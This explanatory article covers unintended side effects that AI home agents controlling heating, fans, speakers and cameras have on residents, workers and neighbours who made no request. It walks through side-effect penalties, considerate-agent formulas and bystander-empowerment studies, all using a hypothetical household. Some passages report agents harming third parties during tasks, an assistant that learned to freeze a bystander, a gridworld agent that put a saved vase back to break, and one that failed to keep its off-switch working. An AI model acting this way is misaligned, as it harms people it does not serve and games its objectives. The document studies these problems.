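# Side effects on other people when AI agents control household devices

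## How software and AI agents come to control a home

A smart home is a home in which software can read and operate some of the equipment, such as the heating, lights, door locks and cameras. For most of the technology's history, that software followed fixed instructions that the owner wrote or picked from a menu. Companies have since connected large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to the same equipment, so a person can now state a goal in ordinary words and let the program choose the device commands. A home agent is a system that uses a large language model to read the state of household devices and send them commands to carry out a request.

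The account holder is the person whose account controls the devices and whose requests the agent carries out. Third parties are people who made no request but are still affected by heat, noise or locked doors, such as a partner, a guest, a worker or the family next door. A side effect is a change that the agent causes by carrying out a request but that the account holder did not ask for. Before language models were used in homes, engineers faced a similar problem with stored rules that work well alone but conflict when they run together. Many of the methods for keeping a home safe come from that work.

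### An example household

A hypothetical terraced house has three residents: the account holder, who works office hours; her partner, who works nights and sleeps by day; and a lodger. A cleaner comes on Thursdays, and a neighbour shares a wall with the house. The account holder has connected the heating, an air conditioner, a motorised window, an extractor fan, the front-door lock, speakers and an indoor camera. On Monday morning she makes one request of her home agent, to keep that week's energy bill low.

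If the account holder is out between nine and five while her partner sleeps upstairs, there is little movement in the house, and a sensible agent might start by lowering the heating during those hours. The request did not mention her partner, and whether the agent allows for him depends on what it can read, which commands it can send and what limits somebody has put on it.

### Devices, hubs and stored rules

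Some household devices sense, such as motion detectors, and others act, such as locks and window motors. Many do both, such as a thermostat that measures the temperature and switches the boiler. Google's Home APIs, the programming interfaces that let other companies' apps access a home running on Google's system, describe all these devices in a uniform way. A "structure" represents the home and contains rooms, which contain devices. Each device has attributes (the window is 40 per cent open), emits events (someone pressed the doorbell) and responds to commands (close the window). The only other kind of entity is the automation. The APIs have no entity for the people in the rooms, although some devices detect signs of them, such as movement.

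A hub connects household devices to one another and to the internet. Google defines its hubs as devices that allow users to remotely access and locally control equipment built to Matter, an open standard for smart homes. A television can serve as a hub. Because the hub works whether the account holder is home or away, she can change the temperature of rooms she is not in.

An automation rule is a stored instruction with a trigger, a condition and an action, such as "When the front door locks, if it is after eight in the morning, set the heating to 16 °C." Google calls the trigger a "starter" in its automation editor (Oberoi, *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations*, 2026). A routine is a stored sequence of device commands that a trigger starts. For example, saying "I'm home" might turn on the hall light, raise the heating and play music.

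Google's *Commissioning API* reports that automations can use more than 100 signals and commands. The news site 9to5Google lists some of them, including the exact position of a blind, the humidity measured by a thermostat, the volume of a speaker and a long press on a switch. In May 2026 Google added a trigger that the user describes in plain language and software looks for in the camera picture (Google 2026). The company's examples include a raccoon near the bins, children walking up to the door and, for users who have enabled face recognition, a particular named person getting out of a car. In the example house, the cleaner's face could trigger a rule that the cleaner has never seen.

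These are all still stored instructions that exist before they run, so the account holder can read them and an engineer can analyse them. This is true even when a language model writes them. In May 2025 Google announced "Help me create", a feature that lets a user describe the result they want and has Gemini, Google's language model, draft the automation as an ordinary rule.

### Agents that choose commands on request

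A home agent has no such list to inspect beforehand. It might respond to the request about the energy bill by reading the thermostat and the recent heating history. The model then chooses a step, such as a target of 17 °C, and the surrounding program sends the command. The model reads the new state of the house and chooses another step, repeating this until it produces a final answer instead of a command. The same request a week later may lead to different commands, because the readings have changed and because language models usually generate their output with some randomness.

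Ordinary voice requests already leave some choices to software. Google suggests that users try "Make the living room a little warmer", which leaves the assistant to decide how many degrees to raise the temperature. Oberoi reports that since September 2026 a single request can also combine media and device commands, such as stopping the music and turning off the living-room lights. A request for a low bill leaves the software far more to decide, including which devices to adjust, at what hours, and how cold the house may get.

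A language model produces only text, so it controls devices through tool calls. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs, such as "set thermostat" and "17". The program around the model runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is an open standard for offering such functions to language models. Google describes an MCP server as a proxy between an outside service and an AI application. The functions a server offers are called tools, and Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as something the server exposes to a model so that the model can act in the real world.

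The standard saves a maker of home equipment from writing a separate connection for every agent. It also connects agents to many other systems, so an agent that controls the heating may also have access to the account holder's files. Nous Research's *MCP (Model Context Protocol)*, the manual page for an agent called Hermes, mentions databases, file systems and web browsers among the things that Hermes can reach through the standard.

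### Google Home MCP

On 16 September 2026 Google opened early access to Home MCP, which connects outside agents to a Google Home. Google names Antigravity (its own product for programmers), Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw (an open-source personal agent). Any other agent that can call MCP tools may also connect, according to 9to5Google's *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart* (2026). A connected agent has access to every device in the home, from doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, and to the home's event history, according to Constantin's *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (2026).

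Several of the uses Google advertises involve other people. An agent can summarise footage from several cameras, and a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. An agent can also use the stored history of device states to count a week's laundry loads or work out how many hours the lights were on. It can speak through a Google Home speaker when it finishes a long task, and it can build a custom dashboard to replace Google's app. In the example house, an agent looking for wasted electricity could infer from the extractor fan's history roughly when the lodger showers, and could announce its savings aloud while the partner is asleep.

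Google does not let these agents unlock doors, but its earlier restrictions were broader. When the Gemini app first gained control of household devices in 2024, it could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Willison (2024) quotes Google's notice of these limits, which also described home controls as "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes". The two products differ, so the comparison is rough, but some camera actions were restricted in 2024 and cameras are now a selling point. The ban on unlocking doors helps protect against intruders, but the agent can still control the heating, the fan and the speakers, and presumably the motorised window.

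In its developer guide, which Constantin quotes, Google warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. The warning is written for the person who connects the agent, which it describes as controlling devices "on your behalf". A lodger or a cleaner would have no reason to read it.

The number of homes involved must be small for now. Early access is offered in English to subscribers in the United States who pay $20 a month for the Premium Advanced plan, and Bonk wrote in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* (2026) that they would get it "in the coming weeks". The user has to create a project on Google's cloud service, switch on the Home API, configure a consent screen and copy credentials into the agent. Google suggests asking the agent to do this configuration, but Constantin noticed that the prompt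 Google supplies for it still pointed to a test server. Many more devices could eventually come within reach, as Google's *Gemini for Home* puts the number connected to the company's system at over 800 million.

Once someone opts in to Gemini for Home, Google's language-model assistant, Google makes it available on all eligible devices and to everyone in the home. The home cannot switch back to the older assistant, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Other residents have little control over such decisions.

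### Other platforms

The home platforms Amazon Alexa, Apple Home and Samsung SmartThings all support stored routines. Amazon rebuilt its assistant around language models in 2025 as Alexa+. HomeClaw, an independent app for Apple Home, offers an MCP server that works with Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw, according to its entry on Glama, a directory of such servers.

Home Assistant, free software that owners run on their own computer, gives AI agents the most access. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a server that offers Claude, ChatGPT and other AI apps two built-in sets of tools. One set reads and controls the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The other, for administrators only, can read all logs and history and perform any action, which would include unlocking a connected door. A new installation offers both sets by default and leaves the read-only option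 off. Claude asks the person at the keyboard for permission before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow it. Android Authority's *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* describes how its writer gave Claude full access to his own installation in June 2026 and ended up with a tidier one.

### Model checking and SMT solvers

Engineers often use model checking or a program called an SMT solver to work out in advance what a set of rules or commands could do to a home.

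Model checking explores every reachable state of a model. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and the steps between them. If the example house is reduced to a heater that is on or off and a window that is open or closed, the model has four states. At the start, the heater is off and the window is closed. Every command is allowed at any time, but the state in which the heater runs with the window open is forbidden. The model checker follows all possible steps, reaches the forbidden state and returns the path that led there, which is turning on the heater and then opening the window. The engineer then adds a guard to each command, so that the heater starts only when the window is closed and the window opens only when the heater is off. The checker now finds three reachable states, none of them forbidden. Because it has covered every path, this proves that the model cannot reach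 the forbidden state.

Model checking a home is difficult because it has so many possible states. With n devices that are each on or off, there are 2ⁿ states, so ten devices give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. Including temperatures or times of day raises the number further. Practical model checkers use compact representations to avoid visiting the states one by one, and engineers simplify their models.

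An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical constraints can all hold at once. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are bodies of mathematics such as arithmetic.) Suppose that the heating in the example house draws 2 kilowatts and that the week's budget is 100 kilowatt-hours. Suppose also that the partner's bedroom stays warm enough only if the heating runs for at least 45 hours with the window closed, or 60 with it open. Write h for the hours of heating. The constraints are:

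- 2h ≤ 100
- if the window is closed, h ≥ 45
- if the window is open, h ≥ 60

The solver determines that all three constraints can hold together and gives values that satisfy them, such as a closed window and h = 45. If a fourth constraint requires the window to stay open all week, the solver determines that no solution exists, because 60 hours of heating would use 120 kilowatt-hours. A solver always reaches an answer for constraints this simple, but with harder arithmetic it may run out of time or stop without one.

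Both techniques take into account only what the engineer wrote down. If the engineer deletes the two lines about the partner's bedroom, the solver will accept a week in which h = 0.

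## What counts as an unmodelled side effect on someone else

When a home agent lowers the heating to cut the account holder's bill, as she asked, it also makes the house colder for anyone still there. The cold is a side effect because nobody requested it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. People may disagree about whether an effect is undesired. A lodger may like a cool bedroom, the account holder's partner may hate it, and the account holder, who is at the office, may have no opinion.

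### Side effects, malfunctions, misuse and externalities

Side effects can occur when every device works properly. If the agent sets the thermostat to 17 °C and a stuck valve leaves the partner's radiator cold, that is a malfunction. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failures and the results of deliberate attacks from their definition of side effects. Misuse is different because the user intends the harm, as when an account holder has the agent chill the lodger's room so that he moves out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also sorts harm from agents by whether the person running the agent intends it. One of its unintended cases is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for other users.

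*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines an externality in the usual economic sense, as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect and that the people causing it do not fully bear. If the account holder comes home to a colder house than she expected, the cold is a side effect but not an externality, since the cost falls on her. If she orders the heating off in the lodger's room, his cold room is an externality, but she asked for it, so it is not a side effect. Cutting his rent to compensate him may remove the externality. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, because nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

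Economists' standard remedies for externalities are liability and regulation. Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents make this hard because the harm has several joint causes. The lodger's cold night might result from the wording of the request, the model's choice of temperature, a sensor reading that showed the room as empty, and the decision to connect the agent, all together.

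### Three ways an effect can be unmodelled

An effect is unmodelled if it is missing from the agent's objective, its model of how the home works, or its sensor data. Each of these gaps can occur in the example house.

On Monday morning a motion detector shows that the partner is upstairs, and the agent accurately estimates how cold his bedroom will get. It lowers the heating anyway, because the request was about the bill and the agent's objective gives no weight to his comfort.

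An agent may miss a side effect because its model of the home leaves that effect out. The account holder has told the agent to keep the house quiet at night, and the agent can tell that the lodger is asleep. At three in the morning, when electricity is cheap, the agent runs the extractor fan to dry the bathroom, because its description of the fan covers humidity and power but not noise. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes a real prototype with a similar gap. Its model of household devices did not include the noise of an air conditioner, and when a user wanted a room that was both cool and quiet, it turned the air conditioner on.

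The agent must keep occupied rooms at 18 °C, and it can predict how fast the kitchen will cool. But the kitchen has no motion detector, so on Thursday the agent treats the house as empty and turns the heating down while the cleaner is working there.

Each case needs a different fix. The agent had already detected the partner, so another motion detector would not help. Telling the agent to be considerate would not help the cleaner unless it could also detect her, which would mean monitoring her more closely.

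Some gaps appear only when a product reaches new homes. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. The problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. They also note that side effects are hard to identify at design time if the agent can still finish its task. In all three cases in the example house, the agent does finish its task, and the bill falls as requested.

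### Penalties for lost options

The research on side effects grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. The reward is a number calculated with a formula the designer wrote. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase but cannot list everything else in the room that might matter.

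"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalising change in general, but notes that this is difficult. If the penalty depends on how far the world has moved from its starting state, the agent has a reason to resist changes that other people make. In the example house, it would close the window each time the lodger opened it. The designer could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance if a robot stops while carrying something heavy.

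Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general form of such a penalty. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where the baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their own choice of d, called relative reachability, is

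d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; y) is 1 if x and y are the same state, gets smaller the longer the agent would need to get from x to y, and is 0 if the agent could never get there. The penalty therefore grows with the number of states the agent can no longer reach. It is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, whereas a simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline, is the same for both.

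Researchers tested different baselines for measuring side effects in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards of squares that an agent moves around. One gridworld was a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it. In another, the agent earned reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed both behaviours.

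Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals, a method called attainable utility preservation. For an action x in state s, the penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, x) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the most reward that the agent could expect on goal i if it began with that action. The goals need not have anything to do with the task. The researchers generated them at random, and five were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect in one gridworld. A version that looked only one step ahead failed a different test, in which it was supposed to leave its own off-switch working.

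Delayed effects also cause problems when the comparison with doing nothing restarts at every step. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for opening the door, but by the next step the default outcome is a broken vase, so closing the door brings no reward. They instead made the comparison from the start of the task, and rewarded the agent for staying able to complete future tasks that would have been possible had it done nothing.

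Relative reachability, attainable utility and future tasks all measure what the agent itself can still do. Turning off the heating at midnight incurs almost no penalty under any of them, because the agent can turn it on again in the morning, even if a lodger has spent the night in the cold. The penalty would reflect his lost sleep, which the agent cannot restore, only if the description of the house included it.

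The choice of baseline also matters to other people in the home. Doing nothing there usually means leaving the current schedule in place. If the account holder's schedule already turns the heating off at midnight, the cold night is the default and the agent receives no penalty for it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that these baselines are used to measure an agent's impact and are not a standard of good performance.

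### Rewarding an agent for other people's welfare

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) estimated the effect on others by having the program swap places with them. A simulated robot shared a room with a cat, and each could hurt the other in a collision. The robot estimated how good its situation would be in the cat's position and combined that with the value of its own situation. The less weight it put on itself, the fewer cats it harmed, but the longer it took to learn to survive. This method works for harms that both sides can suffer. Software that operates a thermostat does not get cold, so swapping places with the lodger would not reveal what he is losing.

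Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave the agent information about other people's values directly. They used value functions. A value function V assigns to each state the total reward that someone can expect from then on. The agent first completes its task, and the others then act in the world that it leaves behind. It does not know exactly what they value, so it works with a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. During the task it earns its ordinary reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁. On reaching a final state s′ it earns

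α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1, and F summarises how good the final state is for others. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". With α₂ = 0 the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own task reward. The paper offers three choices of F, where s₀ is the state at the start:

- **Expected:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average over the possible value functions.
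- **Worst case:** F(s′) = min V(s′), the lowest value that any V with a probability above 0 gives to the final state.
- **No worse than before:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), which lowers the agent's reward for leaving others worse off but does not raise it for leaving them better off.

A further version distinguishes individuals. It gives each person i a weight αᵢ and replaces α₂ · F(s′) with

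minᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

where Vᵢⱼ is the j-th possible value function of person i. The agent then earns reward according to the expected value of whoever is worst off.

In the main experiment, two simulated agents each had to build a box in a workshop with one key. When the weight α₂ was 0, the first agent finished its box and left with the key. With a small positive weight it returned the key, and with larger weights it also brought extra materials to the workshop for the next agent. The agents' combined reward was highest at a middle weight, because beyond that point the first agent gave up at least as much reward as the second gained.

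Alamdari and colleagues also let both agents work at the same time, using a version of the formula that adds the other agent's reward, multiplied by a weight, at every step. An agent that kept the key scored −24 and left the other with −123. Returning it lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. Above a weight of 1, it let the other agent go first. The scores then became −33 and −25, and the total stayed at −58.

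An agent that cares a great deal about one person can harm another. In a garden gridworld, an agent with no concern for the gardener trampled her flowers to save time, while one whose concern for her had a weight of 1 walked around them. With a weight of 10, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced another agent to take the longer path too.

In another gridworld, the three choices of F led to different behavior. The agent had to leave a doll for the other agents to play with afterwards. The expected version put the doll close to most of them, and the worst-case version put it where the longest walk any of them faced was as short as possible. The no-worse-than-before version left the doll where it was, because moving it would have taken it farther from one of them.

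### The overnight heating as a calculation

At eleven at night in the example house, the heating is on and the partner has gone to work. Turning the heating off until morning gains the account holder 2 points. The lodger is at home with probability p, in which case the cold lowers his value from 10 to 4. Otherwise it stays at 10. Here α₁ is 1, the weight on the lodger is a, and there is no discounting.

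Leaving the heating on scores 10a. In the expected version, turning it off scores

2 + a(4p + 10(1 − p)) = 2 + 10a − 6ap

so the agent turns the heating off when 6ap is below 2. At a = 0.5, that means whenever p is below 2/3. The no-worse-than-before version gives the same answer, because a cold house never leaves the lodger better off than he was at the start. The two versions separate if he pays a share of the bill, so that a night away with the heating off raises his value from 10 to 12. At a = 0.5, the expected version then turns the heating off whenever p is below 3/4. The no-worse-than-before version gives no credit for the extra 2 points and keeps the limit at 2/3.

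In the worst-case version, turning the heating off scores 2 + 4a for any p above 0, which beats 10a only when a is below 1/3. At a = 0.5, the agent would heat the house all night for a lodger who is 99 per cent likely to be in another city.

The worst-off version needs at least two people to compare. Suppose that the partner's value is 5 with the heating on or off, because he is tired of night shifts, and that he and the lodger both have weight 0.5. Even if the lodger is certainly at home, turning the heating off lowers the lowest value in the house only from 5 to 4. The agent's penalty is half a point and its gain is 2, so it turns the heating off at every p. The rule is meant to protect the worst-off person, but it ignores most of the lodger's loss because the partner was already worse off than the lodger when the heating was on.

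The weights in this version can also give the wrong result. The formula multiplies each value by its weight before taking the minimum. If all the values are positive and one person has a weight of 0, that person's product is 0, so the minimum is 0. The agent then has no reason to avoid harming anyone, as long as the other values stay above 0.

### Work on bystanders since 2025

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured other people's loss of control rather than their welfare. Their measure is empowerment, the amount of information that someone's actions carry about the state a few steps later. Suppose the lodger is equally likely to turn a dial to warm or to cool, and the room always follows. His choice then carries one bit of information about the temperature. If the agent resets the dial every time, the temperature is the same whichever he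 chooses, so his choice carries no information. By Yang and colleagues' definition, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's empowerment, added up over time, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

In one experiment, assistants trained on 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander and boxes that blocked the way. Some learned to increase the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander lost control in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant. Both extremes came from the most capable assistants, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 27 per cent when these assistants increased the user's empowerment. It was 96 per cent when they pursued the user's goal, and they learned to freeze the bystander when it came near the user. A more capable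 assistant therefore does not necessarily do more harm, but its objective matters a great deal.

The reference assistant in these experiments moved at random, which affects what counts as harm. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box because doing so would not have helped the user. A random assistant sometimes frees the bystander, so leaving the box in place counted as disempowerment. It would not have counted as a loss if the reference assistant had done nothing.

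Control and comfort also have to be measured separately, because a person can lose one without losing the other. A lodger who has no access to the thermostat gets cold when the agent turns the heating off, but he loses no control over the temperature because he had none. If he does have a dial and the agent keeps overriding it while holding the room at a pleasant 20 °C, he loses control but stays comfortable.

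Yang and colleagues then gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which lowered the user's reward. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest.

Another recent line of work replaces weights with an order of priority. In an earlier method of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent's task comes first, and it reduces side effects only within a set allowance for doing the task less well. In the heating example, keeping the heating on lowers the task score by 2 points, so an allowance of 1 would leave the lodger cold. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order, so the agent pursues its objective only within a limit on harm to others. Someone still has to choose that limit, but if it is that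 the lodger's value must not fall below 8, no saving on the bill can justify a cold night while he is at home.

### Estimating other people's values

In most of the experiments in *Be Considerate*, the researchers trained the other agents first and gave those agents' value functions to the considerate one. The paper does not test whether an agent can find out what other people value. The researchers suggest that a real agent might learn this by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and list the lack of a realistic method as a limitation. Observation works badly for the lodger. If he cannot change the thermostat, he leaves no record of the temperature he would choose, and watching him more closely is itself a side effect on him.

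Errors in the estimates change the decision. With a = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the expected version keeps the heating on if the lodger would lose 6 points without it, since his weighted loss is 2.4. If the agent underestimates his loss as 3, the weighted loss is 1.2 and the heating goes off. A cleaner missing from the calculation effectively has a weight of 0.

Researchers can avoid the problem of discovering what people want by supplying their preferences in a simulation. In *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), language models played the members of families sharing homes and suggested heating levels. Each received a list of the other members' heating preferences, and the researchers averaged the suggestions within each family.

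### Adding values up

The expected version also assumes that a point means the same for the lodger as for the account holder. If the lodger rates his nights out of 100 instead of 10, his loss becomes 60. At a = 0.5, the agent then turns the heating off only when p is below 1/15, even though he is no colder than before. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this as a classic philosophical problem. The weights could correct for different scales, but they would then have to reflect both how one person's points convert into another's and how much each person matters. In a home, the account holder would probably set the weights.

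Even when gains and losses are measured on a common scale, adding them up allows small gains to outweigh a serious loss. If four people each gain 2 points from a lower bill and all the weights are equal, their 8 points exceed the lodger's loss of 6. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describe two alternatives. Generalised Gini weights count people more heavily if they are doing worse, and a voting method combines the preferences of a group. The weights would help the lodger if he were one of the people doing worse. A vote might not help him, since the account holder and her partner could outvote him.

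### From reward functions to written requests

People instruct a home agent with a sentence rather than a reward function for the house. Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. A request to keep the bill low has the same gap as the reward for moving the box, since it specifies one thing and leaves out everything else.

A heating agent whose reward function has no term for a lodger gives him no weight. A language model may allow for him without being told, because it has learned from human writing that people in unheated rooms get cold. But it has no coefficient for the lodger that an engineer could read or set. Adding "be considerate of the lodger" to the request does not fix his weight at a value such as 0.5, and the model might heat the house for him one night and not the next.

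The agent could also ask whether he is at home, which would settle p, but models do not necessarily learn to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training small tool-using models on examples of what not to do. None of the resulting models learned to ask which person the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

An engineer could put the formula in a separate program between the model and the thermostat. When the model sent a command to turn off the heating, the program would compare 6ap with 2 and block the command if 6ap, the lodger's weighted loss, were larger. The results of the overnight calculation would then hold for that program, whatever the language model did. Someone would still have to supply the lodger's loss, the probability that he is at home and the weight he gets.

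## People who live with the devices but do not control them

The lodger can judge how a cold night affects him better than any model can predict it. He can tell the home agent only if the system has somewhere to record his answer and the account holder lets him use it. The cleaner and the neighbour have even less access than he does. Researchers usually call these people bystanders and have mostly asked them about cameras and microphones. There is much less research on heat, light and noise.

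### Residents, visitors and neighbours

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts bystanders by their relationship to the owner of the devices. Live-in bystanders include tenants and family members, visiting bystanders include friends and domestic workers, and uninvolved bystanders include neighbours and passers-by. The categories come from research on data collection, but they are also useful for physical effects because the groups differ in what they know about the devices, how easily they can object and how hard it is for them to leave.

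The partner and the lodger live in the example house, so within a few weeks they will probably know when the heating drops and which rooms have sensors. They can complain over dinner, though the lodger may hesitate if the account holder sets his rent. Neither can get away from the devices without moving out, and the devices affect them even while they sleep.

Visitors usually know less about a home's devices than the people who live there. *I would have to evaluate their objections* (Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups with 21 people and a later survey of 386 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and race. Ninety-one per cent of those surveyed had encountered smart devices that somebody else owned, but people do not always recognise what they are looking at. One focus group member knew only that a household had a "weird device" and sensors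 all over the house. About a third of the people surveyed go into other people's homes for work, and 63 per cent of that group had seen a smart device there. A dinner guest who feels cold can borrow a jumper or go home early, but a cleaner who leaves before finishing may lose pay.

Some workers live in their employer's home, so they lose their housing if they leave the job. The law can make leaving even harder. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) describes a sponsorship system in Jordan under which domestic workers cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without the employer's written approval.

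A neighbour may hear an extractor fan through the shared wall at three in the morning, but she has no app that shows why it is running. She can knock on the door and complain. If that fails, her other options, such as a formal noise complaint or moving, are slow or expensive.

### The person who sets up the devices

In many shared homes, one person chooses, installs and runs the devices. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied how this works among partners, roommates, and parents and children. They found tensions when people chose and installed a device, during everyday use, when something went wrong, and over the long term, according to the summary in *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2022). The more technically skilled residents could use more of the devices' functions, knew more about what the other residents were doing, and could stop them from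 using a device.

*We Just Use What They Give Us*, a study based on an online survey and one-hour interviews, calls people who add new functions to a home "pilot users" and those who do not "passenger users". The researchers found that pilots and passengers commonly lived together. The homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

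People can lose control of a device without anyone intending it. Anyone at home can turn the dial on an ordinary thermostat. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) notes that the person who installs a smart one may leave other residents unable to control it, deliberately or by accident. A talk on *Control in Context* (2026), a study of how people operate their smart homes, quotes a participant who said that if he adds a routine in one manufacturer's app, his wife "can't change it".

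A partner who wakes up cold at two in the afternoon could ask to see a heating routine, but if a home agent chose 17 °C that morning, there may be no stored rule to show her. Even without an agent, Zeng and Roesner point out, a resident who notices something odd may be unable to tell whether it was caused by another person, a faulty automation, a rule that somebody else installed or an attack. With an agent in the home, she would have to consider that as a possible cause too.

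### Studies of physical control

Zeng and Roesner built an app for sharing control of a home and tested it for a month in seven Seattle-area households, including couples, roommates and families with children. The app worked with Samsung SmartThings, which at the time gave each additional user either full administrator powers or no account.

In the new app, an administrator could assign each person the role of administrator, child or guest, and block particular people from using a device. The administrator could also let people operate a device only when they were at home or near it. Someone without access could ask for permission, and parents could let children use a device under supervision. Residents received notifications about what the devices were doing.

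The location rule was partly a courtesy, since it could stop a person from switching the lights remotely while others were in the room. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a home agent, because the agent is never in the room and the account holder who made Monday's request may be at her office. A strict version would block nearly everything the agent does.

Some households did not need technical restrictions, because their members already treated one another considerately. Others wanted complicated combinations of rules, but the app became harder to use as the researchers added options. The study deliberately covered households without serious hostility, so its results do not show whether the controls would protect someone the administrator doesn't care about. Only administrators could change the access rules, which left much of the original imbalance of control in place.

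In a larger study presented in 2018, researchers in Germany and the United States asked 425 people in the US who should be allowed to use which capabilities of household devices, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *More rules for the intelligent household*. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities, such as playing music, ordering goods online or turning on lights. They decided whether each of six people should be allowed to use it always, sometimes or never: a spouse, a 16-year-old, an eight-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. Averaged over the capabilities, 93.5 per cent of participants would always allow a spouse, 10.3 per cent a babysitter and 0.7 per cent a neighbour.

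Participants answered as owners deciding whom to trust with their devices. An owner can reasonably keep a neighbour from operating the lights, but the neighbour also has an interest in a quiet night, and the survey did not ask whether she should be protected from the devices. Some participants considered other people's comfort anyway. About two-thirds said the time of day should affect who may play music or run a robot lawnmower, and they tended to favour hours when others would not be resting. Forty-four per cent said it might matter who else was nearby, but their explanations were mostly about whether the owner was there to supervise or give permission.

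Connected devices can also improve life in a shared home. Apthorpe and colleagues interviewed 13 people and surveyed 508 others, all in US households with at least two members. In the survey, 49 per cent said that connected products had improved their relationships at home, and 23 per cent said that the products had caused disagreements. But 75 per cent had a games console and 64 per cent a smart television, while only 13 per cent had a smart thermostat and 14 per cent connected lights. The favourable balance is probably due in large part to entertainment, and families who enjoy that together may still argue about the heating.

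Most of the other evidence about physical effects is anecdotal. One participant in Cobb and colleagues' focus groups said that someone had accidentally switched off the bathroom lights while a visitor was inside, and the visitor had to send a text message to get them back on. Another worried that a roommate might do the same on purpose during a shower. *The everyday enactment of interfaces* cites Geeng and Roesner's study as reporting that lights turned on in the wrong room, and Zeng and Roesner cite earlier reports of disputes over thermostat settings. None of these studies measured how cold, dark or loud a home became for the people who did not control the devices.

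### Studies of surveillance

There is far more evidence on how it feels to live or work under cameras. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, all of whom were concerned about smart cameras in their employers' homes. A live-in nanny described an earlier job with cameras in her bedroom. Some workers found cameras that detect crying worse than ordinary ones, because an employer could use the records to check how quickly they had responded to a child. Another worker discovered that a smart speaker still stored her predecessor's name, and wondered what it would keep about her.

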